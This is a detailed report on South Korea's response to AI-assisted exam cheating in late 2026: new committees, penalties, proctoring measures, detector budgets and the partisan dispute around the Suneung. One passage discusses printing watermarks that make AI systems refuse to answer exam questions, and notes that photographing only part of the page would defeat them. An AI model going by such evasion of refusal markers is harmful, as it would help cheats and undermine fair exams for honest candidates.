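Ko Min-jung's group is separate from the special committee the party promised on 18 November. Floor leader Han Byung-do announced Ko's group six days later as a task force of the party's National Assembly members. Ko was an obvious choice to lead it because she was the party's senior member on the education committee, and the group's first job was to get the Higher Education Act amendment through that committee. Han also said the group would work on recruitment and licensing exams, since these affect people's careers and livelihoods (iNews24).

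The special committee promised on 18 November began work on 3 December under another lawmaker, Kim Jeong-ho. The Segye Ilbo, a daily newspaper, calls it the special committee on measures to eradicate AI-assisted exam cheating. The Labour, Education and Science ministries took part in its first meeting. The committee planned to analyse suspicious cases and unusual scores across all state exams and to promote technology for detecting smart devices. Edaily reported that it was also considering a ten-year ban for state exams other than the Suneung.

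Much of this repeated what the ministries were already doing. A party committee has no investigative powers, so it would depend on the ministries for exam data. The committee could be more useful in preparing the separate bills for licensing exams.

### The president's call for an overhaul

President Lee made his broadest demand on 20 November, the day after the Suneung. He told his senior aides that the national testing system needed a quick overhaul "from A to Z", because ordinary methods no longer seemed able to stop cheating with AI and advanced devices. He asked officials to study how other countries had responded, how the technology was developing, and what experts and the public proposed, Yi reported.

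Lee wanted the government and private companies to develop ways to detect and block cheating. He also asked for stricter standards for running exams, better supervision and tougher penalties. His order covered every exam and assessment in the public and private sectors, including those that had already taken place. He told officials not to spare staff or money and asked for a comprehensive plan as quickly as possible, but set no specific deadline.

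Four days later the prime minister's new task force divided this work into more manageable tasks. Exam organisers would use the state's own test sites where they could and equip rented ones with radio detectors, screening gates and security cameras, according to Electronic Times. The government would also hire many more specialist proctors and limit proctors' liability. The Labour Ministry was to write a plan covering every stage of an exam.

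Newspim reported that each ministry would investigate suspected cheating in its own past exams. This is practical because the ministries know their exams and hold any surviving records, but it relies on officials to uncover their own failures. The exam agency's review of the tax accountant exam had found nothing unusual. Missing records are another obstacle, and Lim asked officials to consider keeping exam materials for five years longer.

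The most ambitious idea before the task force was an exam paper that AI cannot solve. Given how well AI models had done on the tax accountants' accounting paper, written questions too hard for them would probably be too hard for most candidates as well. Lim more modestly suggested printing prompts or watermarks on the paper so that AI systems would recognise an exam and refuse to answer. This might work with companies that agreed to cooperate, though a cheat could avoid the mark by photographing only part of the page.

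### New rules for licensing exams

The first concrete results came in licensing exams. The Labour Ministry's task force held its first meeting on 19 November, while candidates were sitting the Suneung, and the ministry was already proposing to raise the ban for cheating from three years to ten, as 이 (2026), in *국가자격시험 부정행위 땐 응시 제한 3년→10년*, reported. On 24 November the ministry and the exam agency presented a fuller plan to the cabinet. 김 (2026), in *국가자격시험 감독관 보디캠 단다… 부정행위 최대 징역 5년*, gives the most detailed account of it:

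| Measure | Position after 24 November |
|---|---|
| Proctors check that phones are off, then ring randomly chosen candidates before each paper | In force since 21 November |
| Extra proctors | In force since 21 November |
| Fabric covers over candidates' clothes to block miniature cameras | Among the measures for immediate use |
| Apps that detect Bluetooth signals | Among the measures for immediate use |
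| Ban of ten years in place of three | Planned |
| Maximum prison term of five years in place of two | Planned |
| Reward for informants | Planned |
| Detectors and mobile security cameras | Planned for the first half of 2027 |
| Body cameras for proctors | Planned |
| Publication of the top two scores, the average and the spread of marks in each subject | Planned |
| More practical tests and interviews, and fewer exams overall | Early proposal |

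The ministry promised the details by the end of the year. The table's date for the equipment comes from *Korea to raise ban for AI cheaters on licensing exams* (Jung, 2026), which also lists the Bluetooth apps among measures already in use. But 김 writes that the ministry still intended to use the apps.

The three-year ban applies to technical qualifications, such as those for engineers, but not to the tax accountant exam, which started the scandal. The Labour Ministry also wants a common standard for professional licences, but other ministries control many of them and would have to agree. If they don't, the tax accountant exam could keep its five-year ban while someone caught cheating on an electrician's exam would be banned for ten years.

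The longer prison term may also change less than it appears to, because the general offences President Lee had named already carry up to five years. A specific offence of exam cheating might be easier to prove, because prosecutors would no longer have to fit the case into a general law.

Publishing the marks is sensible, since outsiders caught the top scorer. But it would also invite strangers to scrutinize the results of honest candidates, and anyone who finished first or second might expect the kind of attention this year's runner-up received.

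### The first exam under stricter supervision

The new checks began on 21 November with the exam for security instructors, who train and supervise private guards. Proctors found six violations among 11,554 candidates at 33 sites, or about one for every 1,900 candidates, compared with one for every 5,000 at the Suneung. Electronic Times reported that those caught had tablets or smartwatches with them or had left their phones on, and that at least one phone rang when proctors called it. Six violations are too few to show that cheating was more common than at the Suneung, and none proves that a candidate got help from AI.

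Calling candidates' phones serves the same purpose as the emergency alert at the Suneung without disturbing the whole country. But it works only if the candidate has given the exam agency the right number, and a second phone the agency doesn't know about won't ring.

The agency had begun using specialist proctors, called "AI inspectors", on 25 October, three weeks before the confession. 박 (2026), in *'AI 커닝' 방지에 213억…인력 전문성·미완성 탐지기는 과제*, reported that the agency deployed 666 of them up to 21 November, at exams with 291,891 candidates. That is an average of about 438 candidates per inspector, but the ratio ranged from 81 at one set of technical exams to about 822 at the estate agents' exam on 31 October.

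The inspectors also caught six people in those four weeks, in cases involving three pairs of smart glasses, two smartwatches and a tablet. Six people were also caught at the security instructors' exam, and some cases may appear in both counts.

### Money for inspectors and detectors

The National Assembly added 21.3 billion won to the 2027 budget for preventing cheating in licensing exams, money that the government had not originally requested. Of this, 11 billion won will pay for 87,350 inspector placements, enough that the agency plans to assign inspectors to individual exam rooms instead of sharing them across a whole site. That is about 126,000 won per placement, so these are temporary jobs on exam days.

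Finding enough capable inspectors will be difficult. Inspectors need no qualification or experience in AI, and 박 reported that they receive only an hour of training. The agency draws on its existing pool of examiners and on outsiders such as retired police officers. Retired officers may be good at noticing nervous behaviour, but they still need to know what the latest smart glasses look like. Putting an inspector in every room would make it easier to watch candidates closely, but would spread the few people with expertise more thinly.

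Another 7.2 billion won is for 7,200 radio detectors, or one million won each. The detectors were still in development on 4 December, so the plan to introduce detection equipment by mid-2027 depends on a product that nobody has yet shown to work in an exam room. 이데일리 reported that the ministry intends to introduce the detectors next year and keep improving them.

A radio detector picks up signals from a device that is transmitting, so it cannot find a camera that only stores pictures. The ministry's plan therefore includes a second type, the nonlinear junction detector, which sends out a radio signal and detects the distinctive echo that electronic components return. It can find a device even when it is switched off. But it also reacts to harmless electronics, so proctors would still have to work out what they had found.

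The remaining 3.1 billion won will go towards two more digital exam centres and better administration. Permanent centres could help more than extra devices, because staff can install equipment once and test it properly instead of carrying it into a borrowed school on the morning of an exam.

### School and university exams

The Education Ministry tightened the rules for high schools too. A pupil who cheats with a smart device will now get zero in every subject tested that day, instead of only the one in which they were caught. For this year's final exams, schools were to use metal detectors, turn off their Wi-Fi and encourage pupils to wear clothes without buttons or cover the buttons with stickers, Jung reported.

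Universities that set their own essay exams had no common rules to follow. There are 36 of them, and Jung (2026), in *How AI cheating fears are reshaping college entrance exams*, described a wide range of precautions in the weeks after the Suneung:

- **Kyung Hee University** made candidates wear disposable aprons, screened them with metal detectors and sent proctors with them to the toilet.
- **Pusan National University** issued white gowns and carried out three rounds of checks, which turned up two electronic devices.
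- **Kyungpook National University** supplied the pens and erasers, and inspected glasses and analogue watches for hidden electronics.
- **Sookmyung Women's University** banned earplugs and made candidates tie back their hair so that proctors could see their ears.
- **Ewha Womans University** removed watches and clocks, and had proctors announce the time six times in 100 minutes.

Candidates who applied to several universities had to learn each one's rules. Because the rules differed, a cheating method that one university had blocked might still work at another. For example, escorting candidates to the toilet makes it much harder for them to consult a phone there, as the man at Hanyang University's essay exam had done.

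On 8 December the Seongdong police in Seoul referred his case to prosecutors on suspicion of obstructing the work of several universities. The test was Hanyang's own exam, but the Korea Herald's *Police refer test-taker suspected of AI-assisted cheating to prosecution* (2026) calls it "a university entrance exam", which a reader could easily take to mean the Suneung. The referral is therefore not evidence of AI cheating in the Suneung of 19 November.

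## The political dispute around the meeting

The Korea Herald covered the 18 November meeting as both a political story and an exam story. Under a headline about how the last-minute crackdown "tests ruling bloc", Son called the measures "improvised" and wrote that the recent tax accountant case had raised doubts about the government's ability to ensure a fair exam. Son did not attribute these doubts to the opposition.

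Five minutes later the paper published the companion report by Lee and Park, under a headline about a "blame game" over the late checks. The daughter in their report had asked whether her grades would fall because so many others were cheating. Her fear was reasonable, because most Suneung subjects are graded on a curve, so cheating could lower other candidates' grades. Politicians therefore had to answer to half a million anxious households.

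The details of who blamed whom come from other outlets, mainly the Korean news sites iNews24 and Pressian.

### Six months of warnings

The People Power Party's main charge was that the government had known about the problem since May, when proctors caught people using AI glasses in state licensing exams. On 17 November a spokesperson for its lawmakers said the Education Ministry had wasted its time and was now listing the limits of what it could do. He called this cramming by an "amateur" government, iNews24 reported. Jang Dong-hyuk said his party had been demanding measures since the first day of the National Assembly's annual audit of the ministry. When Choi Kyo-jin promised to stake the ministry's fate on the exam, Jang replied that the fate of the whole government was at stake.

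The dates support much of the opposition's criticism, although the authorities had prepared for smart glasses. Those preparations were too narrow and relied too heavily on what proctors could see. The May cases that the opposition cited also involved glasses, so they are weaker evidence that the ministry should have expected a miniature camera.

Han Byung-do answered for the Democratic Party the same day, saying the party and the government would overhaul exam supervision, develop detection technology, toughen penalties and look for irregularities after the exam. In iNews24's account, he did not address the complaint about the previous six months.

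The People Power Party's policy chief, Lim Lee-ja, said the prime minister's televised address that afternoon had neither explained nor apologised for the failure of supervision in the tax accountant exam. The agency that ran the exam had apologised two days earlier, but Lim wanted the government to apologise too.

She also connected the exam to a larger dispute between the parties that did not arise from the cheating. That day the cabinet had approved a law creating a special prosecutor to investigate allegedly fabricated indictments. The opposition regards the law as a way to protect President Lee from his own criminal cases. According to iNews24, Lim said the government moved like lightning to shield the president but did nothing for exam candidates.

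### Choi's answer in the Assembly

Choi Kyo-jin gave the opposition its best grounds for criticism when he told the Assembly's education committee on 16 November that he probably could not catch a cheat himself. The opposition spokesperson replied that people wanted to hear how the state would run the exam, not about the minister's personal abilities. The next day Lee Jong-bae, a former Seoul city councillor from the People Power Party, filed a criminal complaint against Choi for dereliction of duty (Wikitree). Anyone in South Korea can file such a complaint, and the courts generally require proof that an official deliberately abandoned a duty, so the complaint is more a sign of the political mood than evidence that Choi is in legal trouble.

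Kim Min-seok called the answer a mistake that Choi should have corrected quickly, Pressian reported on 17 November. Kim was treating it as a slip of the tongue, but it was probably accurate, as the teachers' survey in October suggests. Choi's real difficulty was that, as the minister responsible for the exam, he had no better method to offer the teachers who would have to do the job.

### Whether to postpone the exam

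On the morning of 16 November, Jang called on the government to consider postponing the Suneung. He argued that a crackdown on smart glasses could not reassure candidates when the top scorer had used a miniature camera (Wikitree). Choi rejected the idea the same day.

On 16 November, Jang had asked the government only to consider a delay. On the morning of the exam, 19 November, when a delay was no longer possible, he blamed the government for not ordering one. He pointed out that it had postponed the Suneung by a week after the Pohang earthquake, claimed that this had caused no confusion, and accused the government of using the fear of greater confusion as a pretext for going ahead. He also called the president "Suneung-nyangi", a play on the top scorer's nickname, "Semu-nyangi", which means roughly "tax kitty" (iNews24).

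The Pohang earthquake shows that the exam can be postponed at the last minute. It struck on 15 November 2017, the day before that year's exam, and the government announced the postponement the same evening. But Jang was wrong that the postponement caused no confusion. Some candidates had already thrown away their textbooks and had to find new ones, and universities had to move their own tests.

The reason for the delay was also different. The earthquake had damaged school buildings, and a week was long enough to inspect them and find replacements. In 2026, a week's delay would not have solved the problem, because the exam agency's radio detectors were still in development on 4 December. A Suneung on 26 November would have relied on much the same stickers, metal detectors and tired teachers.

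A week's delay would still have been useful. Proctors could have trained in person instead of by video call the day before the exam, and candidates would have known what to wear. The police, who questioned the top scorer on 17 November, might have learned enough about his method to tell proctors what to look for. But would-be cheats would have had another week to buy equipment, and the authorities would have had to guard the question papers for longer. Hundreds of thousands of honest candidates had also planned their revision around the original date.

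Keeping the date was, on balance, slightly better than delaying. The delay would probably have made the same checks calmer but done little to help proctors find a well-hidden camera. By 16 November, neither party could make up for the time lost between May and October, which mattered most.

A witness at the opposition's own hearing on 23 November complicated the argument. The man, a mock-exam writer identified in reports only by his surname, Hong, said the main problem was the authorities' late response. But he added that once the opposition had raised the possibility of a delay, officials were so anxious to avoid alarm that they stressed stability and missed their chance to block cheating, according to 김 (2026), in *12년 공부하고 잠재적 범죄자"⋯수험생·학부모 '늑장 대응' 분노*. The second point is hard to accept. Jang spoke three days before the exam, so his demand could have set the ministry back a day or two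 at most. The prime minister announced her package the day after his demand, which suggests that the pressure may even have sped up the government's response.

Jang also opposed the measures the government adopted instead of a delay. He dismissed the reward for informants, and on the day of the ruling bloc's meeting he attacked the president's idea of sending emergency alerts during the exam. He wrote that a candidate interrupted for even ten seconds loses more time than that, because it takes time to get back into a question (iNews24). He doubted that extra time would make up for this, and he warned that a candidate who refused to leave could disrupt a room for 20 or 30 minutes instead of the two or three Lee expected.

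His first point was good, and the last alert did go off during a paper. His second was a reasonable warning about an untried procedure, though proctors reduced the risk in the morning by waiting for the paper to end.

### The meeting as an answer

By the morning of 18 November, the ruling bloc faced a demand for a delay, a criminal complaint against the education minister and a threat to remove both him and the prime minister. The Democratic Party made the consultation its main message of the day, which 한 described as an all-out effort in response to that criticism.

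This helps explain why the meeting took place even though it changed little in the exam rooms. It let Kim Min-seok appear beside the prime minister and promise candidates that they could concentrate on the exam. It also tied the Democrats to the government's performance, so they could not easily have blamed the ministry alone if the exam had gone badly.

### The dismissal threat and the opposition's bill

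Lim Lee-ja had announced on 17 November that her party would submit motions to dismiss Prime Minister Han and Choi as soon as the exam was over. She said the party would move to impeach both if President Lee refused to act on the motions.

The People Power Party could propose a dismissal motion but had almost no chance of passing it. Proposing a motion requires the signatures of a third of the Assembly's members, and passing it requires the votes of a majority of members. The party won 108 of the 300 seats in the 2024 election, enough to propose a motion, but the Democrats held a majority, so it could pass only if Democrats voted against their own prime minister. Even a successful motion is only a recommendation, which the president can ignore.

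Impeaching a minister also requires a majority in the Assembly, and the Constitutional Court must then find a serious breach of the law. The Democrats had already failed to remove a minister this way after the Itaewon crowd crush of 2022, which killed 159 people. They were in opposition but controlled the Assembly, and they passed a motion to dismiss the interior minister, Lee Sang-min. President Yoon Suk Yeol ignored it, the Assembly impeached Lee, and the Court unanimously rejected the case in 2023. A hurried set of exam checks was very unlikely to be enough to remove a minister when poor preparation for that disaster had not been.

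At the same press conference Lim presented the party's own proposal, a special act on cheating in state exams. Pressian gives its main terms, which went further than the government's plan in several ways:

| Subject | Ruling bloc's plan | People Power Party's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the ban | Ten years | Ten years |
| What a Suneung cheat could not sit | The Suneung | Any state exam, including civil service and licensing exams |
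| Prison | Up to five years under existing offences, which also allow a fine | Up to five years, with no option of a fine |
| People who supply equipment or leak questions | Existing law on accomplices | The same punishment as the cheat |
| Equipment and profits | No new rule announced | Confiscation |

The bill would also punish failed attempts and provide a legal basis and a budget for detection equipment in exam rooms. Lim said that day that the framework was more or less ready.

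The second row of the table makes the most difference. An 18-year-old who used a phone in the Suneung could not become a civil servant, a tax accountant or an electrical engineer by the normal exam route until the age of 28 or 29. That would restrict a person's career for cheating in a school-leaving exam, so the constitutional objection that ten years is excessive would be much stronger against this bill than against the government's. Removing the option of a fine would also give judges less discretion in minor cases, although they could still suspend a prison sentence.

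However, the parties agreed on tough penalties before the meeting began. Kim Min-seok had raised the possibility of a ten-year ban at his party's leadership meeting on 16 November, according to the Segye Ilbo, and Lim demanded one the next day. The Democrats had also promised a special act of their own on 17 November, though the ban reached the Assembly as an amendment to the Higher Education Act. The parties disputed who had failed to prepare for AI cheating, but neither leadership argued for lighter penalties.

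### Disagreement within the parties

Kim Moon-soo, who chairs the Democrats' special committee on education, made the party's most awkward intervention. (He is not the conservative presidential candidate of 2025, who has the same name.) On CBS radio on 17 November, he admitted that he saw no obvious solution. He suggested that, as a last resort, exam candidates would have to watch one another, since they were competitors and sat closest to any cheat. Park reports a similar remark by Kim in the National Assembly, so he may have made the point twice.

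Cho Yong-sul, a People Power Party spokesperson, asked whether the Democrats were in their right mind and compared Kim's proposal to telling robbery victims to catch the robber. iNews24 also reports a detail Cho left out, which is that Kim wanted candidates to report their suspicions during a break or after the exam, so that a proctor could check without interrupting the exam. The full proposal is more sensible than it first sounded, but it would still have encouraged candidates to look around the room instead of reading the questions.

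Kim also differed from his leaders on the penalty. On the day of the broadcast he introduced a bill with a maximum ban of five years, half of what Kim Min-seok was promising. A five-year maximum would have been easier to defend in court. The bill also included a system for universities to share records of cheating.

After the exam, other Democrats were more openly critical. Ko Min-jung, who would soon steer the ban through the education committee, said on 20 November that the ministry had done its best and achieved a result but had missed the "golden time" for action, and that Choi had only made people more anxious (Pressian). Four days later, Kim Min-seok said the response should have been more alert. Pressian's headline for that report alluded to the Korean proverb about mending the barn after the cow has gone. The ruling party had come close to accepting the opposition's main charge, though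 it mostly blamed the ministry.

Park Ji-hyun, who led the Democratic Party on an interim basis in 2022, made a different criticism. She argued that the threat to the Suneung resulted from standing by while people used hidden cameras for illegal filming. South Korea has struggled for years with secret filming of women in toilets and changing rooms, and campaigners have long wanted tighter control of tiny cameras. If earlier governments had restricted their sale, exam cheats might have found them harder to buy. The failure to restrict them predates Choi's failure and involves both parties.

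Jang also faced criticism from within his own People Power Party. On 17 November, Bae Hyun-jin, one of its lawmakers, asked whether Jang of all people was going to catch exam cheats, and told him to deal with the cheating inside the party first. She probably meant the party's disciplinary system, since Pressian also reported that day on an ethics committee member who alleged that the party had fabricated a disciplinary case. Bae was using the exam to attack her leader, and her remark is not evidence that the party disagreed about exam policy.

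### Choi's resignation

Choi resigned on Sunday 22 November, three days after the exam. Early that morning, Insight reported that the opposition had urged him to leave of his own accord. It also reported that, when asked whether he would step down, he had said he would have to if the person who had appointed him told him to. In his resignation statement, released by the ministry later that morning, Choi said that the changes just before the exam had inconvenienced candidates and the public, and that he could not escape the criticism that he had failed to prepare in advance (Busan Ilbo).

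President Lee accepted the resignation within about an hour. Pressian described it as effectively a dismissal, which fits the speed of the decision and Choi's comment about waiting for an instruction. But neither report quotes an order from Lee, so Choi may have decided to resign on his own.

The Democrats asked for an expert to fill the post quickly. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations called the resignation late but natural, according to Financial News. The opposition did not consider it enough. The next day, Jang accused the government of "cutting off the tail", a Korean expression for sacrificing a subordinate to protect a superior, and demanded an apology from the president.

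His floor leader, Jeong Jeom-sik, said that removing Han was more urgent than removing Choi. He called the prime minister a scarecrow and argued that the government ignored anything the president had not ordered. The criticism has some basis, because several of the ideas the ruling bloc considered on 18 November had come from Lee's posts the night before. But Han had announced most of the measures before those posts, so she had not waited for his instructions on everything.

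Jang also said the government needed to re-examine all 528 state licensing exams held that year (iNews24). The presidential office had ordered a check of the licensing exams eight days earlier. Jang admitted that the government had "barely" got through exam day, a milder assessment than his warning that morning of irreversible confusion.

### The dispute after the resignation

The dismissal motions seem to have lapsed, and Han stayed in office. On 23 November the People Power Party was asking Lee himself to remove Han, and neither Pressian nor iNews24 mentioned a motion in its report on the party's leadership meeting that day. Choi's departure had made one of the two motions pointless, and the Democrats could defeat the other.

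Lee carried out a reshuffle on 23 November, but the timing is the only apparent link to the exam. Pressian's headline named Kang Kum-sil, the new head of the National Intelligence Service, and three presidential aides moving to more prominent positions. The reshuffle did not include the education ministry. Pressian reported that day that Lee had not chosen a successor to Choi and that the vice minister, Choi Eun-ok, would run the ministry.

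She presented new rules for school exams as acting minister on 24 November, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea toughens school exam rules after smart-device cheating scandal* (2026), and was still acting minister when the education committee passed the ten-year ban on 2 December. The delay was not unusual, since a new minister has to face a confirmation hearing in the Assembly, which can take up to 20 days after the president sends the nomination. But it meant that a temporary official was responsible for deciding this year's penalties and advising on the backdated ban.

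The opposition's hearing on 23 November moved beyond the question of blame. One parent wanted the Suneung to become more like the written part of a driving test, which nobody would bother to cheat in because passing is only the first step. Hong replied that written answers or essays would be hard to mark fairly for hundreds of thousands of people. Jang concluded that cheating methods would always stay ahead of the state if it only tried to block technology (iNews24). His party's bill did not yet reflect that conclusion, since it mainly proposed longer bans, prison and detection equipment.

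He was also inconsistent about punishment. That morning he had accused the president of threatening candidates as if tougher penalties would solve everything, but six days earlier his own party had proposed tougher penalties.

The two parties cooperated more in the Assembly than their speeches suggested. Kim Hee-jeong, the People Power Party lawmaker who had hosted the hearing with Jang, chaired the education committee, and Ko Min-jung of the Democrats chaired the subcommittee that prepared the ban. Both parties therefore helped pass the amendment in the five days from 27 November. Busan Ilbo does not give the vote count for 2 December or mention any objection from the opposition. The amendment did not include the opposition's wider ban covering all state exams, and it is unclear from the reports whether opposition members supported backdating or simply left the problem to the judiciary committee.
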